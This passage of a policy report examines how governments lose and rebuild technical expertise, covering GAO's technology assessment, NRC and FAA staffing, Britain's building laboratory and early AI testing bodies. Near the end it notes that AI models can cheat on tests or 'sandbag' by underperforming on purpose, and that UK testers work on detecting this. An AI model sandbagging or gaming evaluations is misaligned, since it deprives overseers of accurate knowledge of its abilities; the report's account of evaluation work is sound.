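In October 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit adviser to governments, published the most influential outside review. NAPA found that Congress needed more technical help but was becoming less able to use it. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and Congress held 63% fewer hearings in 2015–16 than in 1979–80. Because better reports would do little good without people who had time to read them, NAPA recommended both strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a new adviser's office to help committees hire scientific staff.

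NAPA assumed that Congress had already chosen GAO and didn't evaluate reviving OTA, though people sometimes cite its report as a case against doing so. Michael McCord, a member of the NAPA panel, testified that reviving OTA wouldn't be a terrible idea, but pointed out that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that". He doubted that a revived office would have enough lasting support. That is a prediction about politics, and weak evidence about which kind of office would do better work.

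Supporters of a separate office argue that auditors and forecasters think differently. Takano and another Democratic congressman, Sean Casten, wrote in 2019 that "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates". The House Appropriations Committee agreed that GAO's structure and culture made it harder to reproduce OTA's work. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, worried that the same structure and culture would make it harder for GAO to address questions of values and to do "horizon scanning" (looking for technologies that may matter in the future).

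The record on horizon scanning partly supports them. In 2019 NAPA identified it as the largest gap, but GAO didn't publish the first report in a regular series on future technologies until November 2024. The second came out in April 2026. GAO had already done some strategic forecasting and published many assessments of emerging technologies, so some of its earlier work did look ahead. Still, five years was a long time to start a series, given that the team had doubled in size in under two years.

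In 2025 GAO said it had "substantially closed" the gaps NAPA found, citing its assessments, short summaries, advice to members and network of experts. It also said it had responded to every request from Congress on science and technology. These are good measures of activity and demand, but GAO was judging its own work, and they can't show whether Congress made better decisions. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) credits STAA with probably saving billions of dollars by steering defence programmes away from projects based on faulty science. Even if that is right, finding such savings is closer to GAO's traditional job of finding waste than to what OTA did.

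STAA seems to have restored most of OTA's capacity to explain a technology to legislators, and it probably does this faster than OTA did. It has not clearly restored long-range study on the same scale, and Congress has not restored the shared control that OTA's board provided. A separate office could provide both, but it would again be a small, visible budget item. The objection about duplication would also be stronger than in 1995, because GAO now has a large team that does much of the same work.

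### Cuts to GAO since 2025

Putting technology assessment inside a larger agency exposed it to disputes about the agency's other work. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted six to four to cut GAO's budget from $811.9 million to $415 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*. Democrats called the cut retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld money Congress had approved, Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported. Although the dispute was not about technology, the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, which argues for reviving OTA, warned that the cut put about 2,200 jobs at risk and could eliminate technology assessment entirely.

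The cut did not become law. GAO received $811.9 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the year before, its acting head told the Senate (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). In May 2026 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for another, smaller cut. Its bill would give GAO $611.9 million in fiscal 2027, about $248 million less than GAO had requested (Bloomberg Government 2026, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*).

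A flat budget supports fewer staff when pay and other costs rise. Even if Congress granted its full request for fiscal 2027, GAO could support only 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. Brown's testimony does not include a separate figure for STAA, and GAO had said that STAA's planned growth to 175 people depended on funding. If STAA shrank at the same rate as the rest of GAO, it would have about 149 staff, just above OTA's old limit.

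GAO has continued this work so far. Brown listed 44 technology assessments that GAO had finished or started since 2019, and in November 2026 GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity*, on how AI can help both attackers and defenders. According to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026), GAO plans to continue technology assessments from 2027 to 2032 and to simplify hiring of specialists in AI and data science. The article also reports that many staff have recently left GAO's information technology unit, so some of the new hires may have to replace them.

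## Safety regulators that lost reviewers or relied on outside testing

Congress can vote without a technology assessment, but a company can't build a reactor, sell an airliner or put up a tower block until a regulator approves it. A regulator short of experts therefore has to take longer, check less or rely on someone else's checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost about a sixth of its staff in 16 months and still finished some reviews early. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX. The British government sold its building research laboratory and then bought services from it.

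### How the NRC qualifies its experts

The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its technical reviewers judge whether a company's design and safety analysis meet the rules, and its inspectors check what happens at the plants. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025), recruits generally qualify through self-study, classes and on-the-job training, usually followed by an oral examination, and must continue training afterwards.

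The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2023) requires inspectors to complete the programme within 24 months. Recruits first learn the basics of the agency, the technology and the inspector's role. A supervisor can then certify them to do limited inspections under close supervision. Next, they learn general inspection skills and one of 16 specialisms, such as fire protection or cybersecurity. Finally, a board of at least three people questions each recruit for about two hours, mostly about how to handle realistic situations. The board can recommend full qualification, ask for more training and a second examination, or advise against another attempt.

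The early stages of inspector training can be shortened. The time to basic qualification fell by 24%, or about 1.7 months, in a trial that gave resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant, more time in the plant during training, according to the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025). This implies a drop from about seven months to a little over five. Training for some specialised inspections still often takes years.

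The inspector general gives no such figure for technical reviewers, whose work is closest to judging a new technology. Two years is a reasonable guess for a beginner. An experienced recruit might need much less, because a branch chief can test what they already know and recommend that they skip some or all of the programme.

The audit also found that the NRC couldn't easily count its qualified staff. When a commissioner asked in November 2024 how many qualified licensing and environmental reviewers the agency had, the personnel office had to collect lists from across the agency. The auditors then sought records for 148 people whose jobs required particular qualifications. They obtained proof of qualification for 100. Another 41, more than a quarter of the sample, were still in training and not yet qualified, and managers could find no records for the remaining seven. The auditors chose groups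 they considered important, so the sample doesn't represent the whole agency.

### The NRC's hiring surge of the 2000s

The NRC has grown quickly before. In 2004, nearly three decades after the last order for a new US reactor, it had 3,110 staff. A 2005 law then offered incentives to build reactors, and by September 2007 power companies had told the agency to expect 20 applications for 31 reactors in about 18 months. GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007) reported that the NRC thought it would need about 4,000 people by 2010.

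To get there, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to almost double its hiring from a previous maximum of 220 people a year to about 400, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear agency sets pace in hiring* (2008). It succeeded, hiring 369 people in fiscal 2006, 441 in 2007 and 522 in 2008, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount*. After departures, the agency grew by 169, 241 and 322 people in those years.

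| Date | NRC staff |
|---|---|
| September 2004 | 3,110 |
| August 2007 | 3,536 |
| April 2009 | About 4,000 |
| 2024–25 | About 3,000 (estimated from the inspector general's survey) |
| May 2026 | About 2,500 |

The agency therefore added almost 900 people in under five years, partly by hiring experienced people. The personnel director said at the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2009) that only about a quarter of the recruits of 2006–08 were entry-level, and slightly more than half of the most recent thousand were over 40. But the staff had less experience at the agency than before, because about 2,000 of the 4,000 had arrived in the previous five years. He called absorbing them "our challenge".

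GAO had examined the NRC during this growth, when its new office for reactor applications had about 350 staff and planned to have 500 within a year. The office's managers worried about finding enough project managers, structural engineers and specialists in digital controls. Some technical courses were late, partly because the budget was delayed and partly because companies hadn't settled some features of their designs, so some reviewers might not be able to take them before their first applications arrived. The NRC planned to fill part of the gap by giving about a third of the review work to national laboratories and commercial contractors.

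Whether the new staff finished reviews on time depends on the forecast used. The licence for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about three and a half years, from August 2008 to February 2012. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) compares this with an estimate of two to two and a half years and attributes much of the delay to the approval of the reactor design, including new requirements after the Fukushima accident. But Vogtle took almost exactly the 42 months that the NRC had told GAO to expect in 2007, with 30 months for staff review and about a year for a public hearing. Several later licences took six to nine years, largely because the companies had lost interest in building, so they are poor evidence of how quickly the reviewers worked.

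The agency then gave up much of what it had gained. In 2015, expecting less demand for nuclear power, it began Project AIM, a programme to cut staff by 10% over five years. Many of the people who coordinated training lost their posts, and supervisors took over most of the work of tracking recruits' progress. That partly explains why the NRC later had so much trouble counting its qualified staff. By fiscal 2023 it was again trying to hire 400 people, for an expected new wave of reactors.

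### The NRC's losses since 2025

Between January 2025 and 19 April 2026, 510 permanent employees left the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 59 joined, according to its *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). Commissioner Bradley Crowell later repeated these figures to the Senate. At the agency's usual attrition rate of about 7% a year, roughly 275 people would have left over the same period. Two-thirds of those who left retired, and 112 had taken the government's resignation offer. Many were long-serving, and so many senior leaders left that the head of personnel described a "knowledge vacuum".

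For most of that time a hiring freeze, with exceptions for critical posts, kept the agency from replacing them. The government lifted the freeze for the NRC in January 2026, and by late April another 56 people were due to start. They included the next class of an 18-month graduate apprenticeship, which consists of three months of training followed by three five-month placements. The class has 30 places, up from 23 in 2024, and the programme will now recruit every year instead of every two years. In surveys of departing staff, the main complaints were about work-from-home rules, stress and pay. During the surge of the 2000s, flexible working had been one of the agency's best recruiting arguments.

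The staffing model from earlier in this report gives a rough estimate of recovery time. If the NRC has 2,500 people and loses 7% a year, it needs 175 recruits a year to stay the same size. With 400 a year, as in the 2000s, it would be back to 3,000 early in the third year. Inspectors who joined at the end of that period could need another two years to qualify, so the full recovery could take between four and five years. In May 2026 the agency was looking for about 80 people, mostly from outside. If it hired only that many and 30 apprentices each year, it would keep shrinking.

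But the NRC may not want its old headcount back. It has proposed a budget for fiscal 2027 that is nearly $80 million smaller than its 2026 budget, assuming savings equivalent to 30 full-time posts in licensing and 40 in oversight of existing plants. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it wanted to "do less with less" by dropping work that contributes little to safety.

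The agency's speed so far supports his view. It issued a construction permit for TerraPower's new type of reactor months ahead of schedule, and it renewed the licence of the H.B. Robinson plant in under 12 months, its fastest such review ever. If the agency had been doing a lot of unnecessary work, it could lose many people without losing much output.

Crowell told the senators that the agency could meet its ambitious deadlines because it was reviewing applications for new reactors roughly one at a time. He said it would struggle when several arrived together, each with a different technology, and might lack people with the right skills. Another commissioner, Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that pressure to meet deadlines makes errors more likely. He had said a week earlier that the workforce was the smallest in well over a decade and that the trend was "untenable" if the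 agency was to license on time and oversee plants effectively.

Both explanations could be right. The TerraPower review began in 2024, so experienced people who have since left may have done much of it. Finishing early is also weak evidence that the reviewers missed nothing, since mistakes might not become clear until a plant has run for years. Having to review several unfamiliar designs at once will be a better test of the NRC's capacity.

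### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The FAA, which took about eleven years to rebuild its air traffic controller workforce, also has to approve every new type of airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so for decades it has appointed people inside the manufacturers to do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these people itself, and they dealt directly with its engineers. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system in which it ran an approved unit and picked the members.

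For a new aircraft, Boeing would propose how to show that each part of the design met the rules. The FAA decided which findings of compliance its own engineers would make and which it would leave to a unit of Boeing employees, who examined the company's tests and calculations and approved them on the government's behalf. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first kept much of this work but later handed most of it to the unit.

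The FAA lost knowledge of the 737 MAX's design. The aircraft's automatic MCAS system could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers responsible for judging its safety didn't fully understand the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

After the crashes, an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. Its members included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation regulators. The panel reported in October 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, while the Boeing unit had about 1,500. It did not object to delegation, even on a large scale, but it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently,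 and that some members of the unit had reported undue pressure. It also told the FAA to check whether the office had enough experienced engineers. It reasoned that the FAA should decide what to keep in-house according to the risk, and that a shortage of engineers could force it to delegate work regardless of the risk.

In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that engineers in the same office were still struggling to balance approving designs with overseeing the Boeing unit. The FAA had not yet focused its oversight on the greatest risks, and the unit's structure didn't ensure that its members were independent enough.

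In October 2018, the month of the first crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020 it passed another that reversed much of this. The new law required the FAA to approve the individual members of a company's unit and give them advisers within the agency. Companies had to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA couldn't delegate certain critical findings until it had checked the assumptions behind them. The law also made it illegal for companies to interfere with unit members' work and authorised money for the FAA to recruit engineers, software experts and specialists in how pilots behave.

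Recovery has been slow and is hard to measure, because the law did not specify how many engineers the FAA needs. In February 2024, an expert group created by the law found that some Boeing staff still doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not refitted its bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, so it reveals little about the engineers who approve designs, but it led the FAA to put more inspectors in the factories.

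The FAA took back the job of certifying each finished 737 MAX in 2019 and each 787 in 2022. In September 2025, nearly five years after the law, it let Boeing resume some of this work in alternating weeks. That suggests the FAA had become more confident in Boeing's production. It doesn't show that the agency now has enough experienced engineers to judge a new flight control system by itself, and no other evidence settles that question.

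### Britain's privatised building laboratory

The FAA kept its engineers and handed off part of their work, but the British government privatised a whole laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), in 1997. BRE dated back to 1921 and had become a leading authority on how buildings burn. It advised ministers on building rules and tested materials. After privatisation, it kept advising the government under contract, but it also depended on fees from manufacturers who wanted their products to pass its tests.

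In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE)'s work on the fire safety of external walls had suffered from poor practice, weak oversight and a lack of scientific rigour. It also found that BRE had sometimes put its customers and its position in the industry ahead of public safety. In 2014, for example, BRE tested insulation of the kind later used on the tower. Its report on the test left out the fire-resistant boards that had helped the system pass.

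The inquiry dated BRE's poor work from 1991, six years before privatisation, so public ownership had not guaranteed good testing. The government also ignored some of the good evidence it received. In 2001 BRE tested cladding with the same kind of plastic core as the panels on Grenfell Tower, and it burned violently. The government did not publish the result or tighten the rules.

However, privatisation left the government with few staff of its own who could question BRE's work or act on its warnings, so the department was no longer what the Health and Safety Executive calls an "intelligent customer". One official, who had come from BRE, was responsible day to day for the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings. The inquiry thought he had too much freedom and too little supervision, and he told it that he had become a single point of failure.

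Parliament created a Building Safety Regulator in 2022, initially as part of the Health and Safety Executive. Since October 2023, developers in England have needed its approval before they start building a residential block of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building. In mid-2025 decisions were taking well over six months on average, and housebuilders complained that finished designs were going unbuilt. The regulator replied that many applications were too poor to approve.

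Part of the problem was that the regulator didn't employ enough specialists for the task it had been given. For each application it had to assemble a team that included a building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer, often by borrowing people from local councils and fire services that were short of them too. In June 2025 the government announced a faster process, more than 100 extra staff and more in-house expertise. It also decided to move the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, and a new body took over in January 2026.

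The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator whose duties would include testing and certifying products. In February 2025 the government accepted the single regulator but said it should not test or certify products, because it would then have to police its own work. The objection is fair, but a separate public laboratory would avoid it. Almost three decades after selling its laboratory, the government has rebuilt some of its ability to judge other people's tests of building materials but has chosen not to resume testing them itself.

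### Whether the ability returns by itself

In all three cases the government had to decide to rebuild, and in two of them it did so only after many people had died. The NRC is the most encouraging example, because a change in the law and the prospect of applications were enough to start its hiring surge in 2005. It could also detect a shortage, because companies pay most of its costs through fees and complain if reviews are late. Its programmes for qualifying recruits survived the cuts, though its records suffered.

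Delegation removes those signals. When Boeing's unit approved a design or BRE tested a wall, the certificate arrived on time and gave no indication that the government could no longer have done the work itself. Delegation also deprives government engineers of the practice they need to become good at judging such work. The 1997 sale of BRE and the 737 MAX are extreme examples, so they can show how delegation fails but not how often.

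The case for delegation is still strong. A company's engineers have worked on the product for years and know where its weak points are. To match the 1,500 people in Boeing's unit, a regulator would have to hire more than 30 times as many people as its oversight office had, and most of the suitable candidates would already work for Boeing. It would also have to pay them between new aircraft, when they had less to do. US airlines went from 2009 to early 2025 without a major fatal crash while the FAA was delegating heavily. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit, but the record is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation is reckless in general.

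A company's superior knowledge of its product is also a reason not to delegate too much to it. If only the company understands the product, the regulator must rely on it to identify the risky parts, and the company may be wrong or have reasons to play them down. The FAA did not object to MCAS because the officials with the authority to do so lacked the understanding of it that Boeing's staff had. The NRC's use of national laboratories in 2008 was less worrying than the FAA's use of Boeing because the laboratories had no stake in the result. A regulator that uses outside laboratories still needs officials who can judge their work.

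A regulator needs more technical reviewers when a product is unfamiliar. For a routine change to an old airliner, a few people who read the company's results and occasionally repeat a test may be enough. For a new flight control system or type of reactor, the regulator has to understand the design well enough to choose which tests to run itself. It needs to hire reviewers before the application arrives, because a new inspector could take two years to qualify.

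## Whether lost experts come back and how quickly replacements are hired

An office that needs two years to train a beginner could save most of that time by rehiring experts it has lost, who already know the work and can teach recruits. Suppose a quarter of the 50 experts who left in the staffing model's original example came back after a year and could work unsupervised at once. With no limit on training, the office would recover in year 7 instead of year 8. If a shortage of teachers limited it to one recruit for every four qualified staff, the returning experts would save more time, and the office would recover in year 9 instead of year 12.

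### How long federal hiring takes

The average federal hire in the US takes 87 days, according to Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, an article on the website of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* reported an average of 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, four days longer than two years earlier. The average was still 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk, and in 2025 OPM told agencies to get it below 80.

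The drop to 87 days may reflect more efficient hiring, but agencies were also filling a different mix of jobs because the 2025 freeze exempted immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. Specialist posts can take longer than average to fill. The GAO Office of Inspector General found that GAO needed about 103 days in fiscal 2024 to fill posts in critical fields such as contracting and information technology.

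The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the old average hiring time of 101 days into 55 days from a manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 days from then until the person started work. The first stage can take longer if the job description is outdated or nobody on the shortlist is suitable, which may force the manager to start again. The second stage presumably includes most of the background check. A top-secret clearance can add months because investigators look into years of a candidate's life.

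Direct-hire authority lets an agency hire without scoring and ranking applicants or applying the usual preference for veterans. This can shorten the first part of hiring, but it doesn't speed up security checks.

The average hiring time of 101 days is short compared with two years of training, so meeting the 80-day target would barely change how long an office takes to recover. Slow hiring probably does more harm by losing good candidates to faster employers. The average also excludes any delay before a manager asks to fill a post.

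GAO found that OPM's staff also fell by 1,052 people, or 35%, between December 2024 and March 2026, which reduced its institutional knowledge and capacity to operate.

### Layoffs in 1981

Seven months after laying off staff in 1981, federal agencies had rehired about a quarter of them, according to OPM figures in GAO's *Rehiring of Involuntarily Separated Federal Employees* (1983). That includes people who went to a different agency, so the share who returned to their old office was probably lower. About 30% of those laid off in fiscal 1981 were still unemployed after seven months.

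The government had openings for more of the staff it laid off than it rehired. It laid off 5,127 full-time permanent staff in 1981 and hired about 63,000. It hired 595 of the new employees into the same place, occupation and grade as jobs that laid-off staff had recently done, or about 12 for every 100 people laid off. GAO couldn't tell whether the former staff had turned these jobs down or never received an offer, so the figures don't show how many would have come back if asked.

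### Why controllers opposed rehiring their former colleagues

The air traffic controllers dismissed for striking in 1981 are the best-documented group of experts a government could have rehired but mostly didn't. In 1986 Congress was considering a bill to let the FAA rehire some of them. GAO surveyed current staff, managers and dismissed controllers for its report *FAA Staffing* (1986). About 60% of current controllers, supervisors and other staff opposed rehiring any of the strikers, as did 85% of managers at the largest facilities.

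More than 90% of the staff who were opposed gave the same four reasons:

- Rehiring would hurt morale.
- There would be bad feeling between strikers and non-strikers.
- There was no fair way to choose whom to take back.
- The strikers had ignored a two-day chance to return in 1981.

Only 20% of opponents gave safety as a major reason, although the head of the FAA had raised it.

People hired since the strike were more opposed (69%) than those who had worked through it (57%), so loyalty to colleagues who had kept the system running can't fully explain the opposition. Recruits may have worried about competition for training and promotion. Opposition was also much lower among staff who thought their facility was understaffed (45%) than among those who thought staffing was adequate (74%).

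About 500 controllers dismissed by the FAA had won their jobs back on appeal by January 1985. About half of the controllers then working said these returns had hurt morale at the time, but by 1986 about two-thirds saw either no effect or a good one. Fewer than 10% thought the returning controllers had made the system less safe.

The returning controllers also requalified quickly. They reported taking 4.1 months on average, and managers put it at 6.1 months, while training a new recruit took about three years. The managers' average leaves out the 19 people, out of 161, who did not requalify, some of whom may have resigned or transferred. Even counting all 19 as failures, 88% succeeded, compared with 41% of the beginners who entered the FAA's academy between 1981 and 1992.

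About 94% of the dismissed controllers surveyed were interested in returning. Nearly all of them had jobs, but 70% earned less than they would have at the FAA. Their answers about possible conditions show that someone can be interested in returning and still be far from deciding to do so.

| Condition | Current staff in favour | Dismissed controllers who would return on it |
|---|---|---|
| No back pay | 92% | 81% |
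| A probation period | 81% | 68% |
| Rehired staff must be a minority at each facility | 59% | 77% |
| Seniority from before the strike restored | 38% | 95% |
| The FAA decides where they work | 74% | 23% |

The first column overstates support for rehiring because it covers everyone who favoured it but only about 30% of those opposed. The last row combines two similar questions: whether the FAA should send rehired controllers where it needed them most, and whether the dismissed controllers would return with no say in where they worked. The best argument for rehiring was that it could staff the facilities with the worst shortages, but fewer than a quarter of the dismissed controllers would have accepted a job on those terms.

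In September 1985 the FAA had about 3,900 fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike. If 23% of the 10,000 dismissed controllers had returned and 88% of those had requalified, the FAA would have gained about 2,000 within roughly six months, or about half the shortfall. This estimate is probably optimistic, because some of the dismissed controllers had been trainees and most had been away longer than those who won their appeals. GAO also had no usable address for about 325 of the 800 it tried to survey, and those people may have been the least likely to return.

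### Who has come back since 2025

After the cuts of 2025, agencies soon refilled some of the posts they had paid people to leave. Government Executive's *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (2026) reports an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. By June 2026, agencies had hired nearly 20,600 people into the same units and occupations as staff who had taken the resignation offer. The new hires were on average 1.4 grades lower on the federal pay scale than the staff who left. Among FBI criminal investigators, the gap was 3.1 grades.

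OPM replied in *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* that the Partnership's job categories were too broad to show that one person had replaced another, and that 20,600 is less than 15% of the 139,928 people who took the offer. Both objections are reasonable, and they suggest that most of the lost capacity had not returned. OPM also defended hiring less experienced people, saying that agencies need successors for the 44% of federal employees who are over 50.

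The Partnership counted replacements, 63% of whom came from outside the government, but did not count returning staff. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences* (December 2026) is more useful on whether people came back. The institute, part of the Department of Education, produces national education statistics and evaluates federal programmes. It lost 170 of its 192 staff between January 2025 and January 2026, and its statistics centre shrank from 104 people to 12.

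The department decided in March 2025 that 20 people would be enough for the institute's legal duties, but GAO found no analysis to support that number. Six months later the institute concluded that it lacked certain skills and began to rebuild. It hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had previously laid off, and advertised at least 12 more posts.

The wait was very short, and the institute evidently knew whom to call, but the seven people were about 4% of those who left. The 500 controllers who won their appeals were about 5% of those the FAA lost. The staffing example's assumption that a quarter return is therefore optimistic for a single office.

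A statistician who returned to the institute would also have found much of the old operation gone. The department had ended 108 of the institute's contracts, some for studies required by law, and two people were filling five of the institute's six leadership posts in September 2026. The statistician would know how to design a survey but would still need a team and contractors to run it.

Formal reinstatement doesn't always bring someone back to work either. AIP reported that some recent hires at the science agencies who had been fired and reinstated stayed on leave for months, some until December 2025. Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026) describes one fired employee who returned to the same programme as a contractor, so the programme regained that person's knowledge, but not as in-house capacity.

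### Whether people want to work for the government

In 2025, agencies fired about 25,000 probationary staff, mostly recent hires or employees who had just changed jobs. A judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not order agencies to take the staff back, saying many "would no longer be willing or able to return to their posts". More than 300 of the fired staff later answered a survey by 27 UNIHTED, a group that supports staff of the National Institutes of Health. About 17% of respondents were still unemployed after a year, and 68% of those with new jobs were earning less than before.

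Those answers suggest that some could have been persuaded to return, but about 82% of respondents didn't trust their agency's top leaders. One who had returned wrote that living in fear of being fired again made it hard to concentrate. Respondents chose to take part, so people who had happily moved on are probably underrepresented.

A larger group may also be reluctant to return. In July 2026 the National Active and Retired Federal Employees Association surveyed current and retired federal workers, and nearly two-thirds said they would not enter public service again, according to CBS News' *Federal workers sour on government work, decrying eroding job security*. They mostly blamed current conditions and did not regret their careers. But people who would not choose the same career again might still accept a job offer. The survey also covered all kinds of federal work, and scientists and engineers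 may have better alternatives than most.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'We're begging'*, reported that the share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9% in September 2024, before the cuts, to 7.9% in January 2026. "We're begging for people to come in," the transportation secretary told students that November. Elizabeth Linos, who studies public management at Harvard, said the government was sending young people mixed messages about whether it wanted talent and had told them these jobs weren't secure.

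But the falling share of young employees is weak evidence that graduates have lost interest. A hiring freeze keeps out new entrants, and firing probationary staff removes many of the youngest, so the share would have fallen even if just as many graduates had wanted to apply. The FAA hired a record number of trainee controllers, more than 2,000 in a year, after a campaign aimed at people who play video games. Unemployment among recent graduates was above the overall rate, so some may have been willing to accept a less secure government job.

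Universities may be losing some of the scientists the government would like to recruit. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found that barely half of the young scientists they surveyed expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the US fell by 21 points. Government agencies could benefit if these scientists leave universities but stay in the country, but will have fewer people to choose from if they emigrate.

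### The US Tech Force

The US government's largest attempt to replace lost technologists began within a year of the cuts. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies build and buy software. Almost 20,000 technology staff left the government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the US Tech Force, which would recruit 1,000 mostly early-career engineers and data specialists for two-year terms. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the recruits might be in place as early as the end of March 2026.

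| Date in 2026 | Tech Force members at work |
|---|---|
| May | 10, with 180 to 200 hired |
| June | About 60 |
| November | About 500 |

The November figure comes from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If hiring continued at its June-to-November pace, Tech Force would reach 1,000 engineers in about May 2027, more than a year late.

The gap in May between the number of people hired and the number at work suggests that much of the delay came after selection. The Energy Department's chief information officer also complained that onboarding was slow. Kupor said that personnel offices were unsure which usual rules applied and weren't used to choosing from a central list of candidates. Another official blamed the hiring preference for veterans, and his agency temporarily put him on leave after he wrote about it.

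The Tech Force has still grown faster than earlier schemes. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the previous administration's drive to recruit AI specialists hired about 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps, an existing scheme for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 class. The Tech Force's higher pay probably helps. Its members earn $150,000 to $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its Washington fellows at $86,000.

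Five hundred people equal about 2.5% of the technology staff who left, and few of them are likely to be returning staff. OPM is using a hiring authority that doesn't give laid-off federal employees their usual priority. Recruits enter at the second-highest grade of the main federal pay scale, but one person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates didn't have the experience typical of that grade. Judging the programme by recruits' grades would therefore overestimate how much expertise it has restored.

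The two-year term is a greater obstacle to rebuilding assessment capacity. A nuclear inspector can take two years to qualify, so a beginner on a Tech Force contract could leave just as they became qualified to work alone. If the programme placed 500 people every year, it would never have more than about 1,000 at once. Many members also work in separate Tech Force teams, so permanent staff may learn little from them.

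The short fellowship term suits work that a skilled recruit can start quickly, such as writing software or searching insurance claims for fraud. It may also attract people who would never consider a government career. Newhouse (2026) reported in November on a House bill that would make it easier for fellows to stay (*Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

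## Government AI testing bodies since 2023: the UK, the US and the EU

Hardly any government had employed people to test AI models before 2023, so governments couldn't save time by rehiring former staff. Britain started with one researcher and began testing unreleased models about eight months later. The US set up its own centre in the same period and was home to most of the leading AI companies, but by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings. The EU gave its AI Office legal powers that the British and American bodies lack, but many of the office's staff do work other than testing.

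### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer gives testers access to a model it hasn't yet released. The testers measure what the model can do, or help someone else do, and tell the developer what they found. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer then decides whether to change anything.

Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, describe three methods that UK AISI combines. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick estimate of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. In uplift studies, which resemble drug trials, volunteers such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure how much better they do. The institute also tests AI agents, which can make longer-term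 plans and use tools such as web browsers.

Testers can run benchmarks within days, but recruiting volunteers for an uplift study takes much longer. UK AISI would have struggled to run such a study in the week or less that it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers therefore have to leave some of the most informative tests until after a model's public release.

The work needs an unusual mix of people. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cybersecurity and biological security, and measurement scientists. Measurement scientists check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. This is harder with AI than with cars because a model can cheat on a test or "sandbag", which means performing below its ability. UK AISI has been experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging.

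Testers also need computing power and software that can run thousands of trials and record the results. UK AISI had to write its own software, called Inspect, which it released for free in May 2024. Other governments and some leading developers now use it, and the institute has since published dozens of ready-made tests. A government starting or restarting a testing body today could skip some of the work the British team did in its first year.

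### Britain's first year

In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. The technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived that June to chair a new taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

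| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | None |
| September 2023 | – | Over 50 | Recruiting and finding partners |
| October 2023 | – | 150 | Demonstrations prepared for an international summit |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Tests of unreleased models under way |
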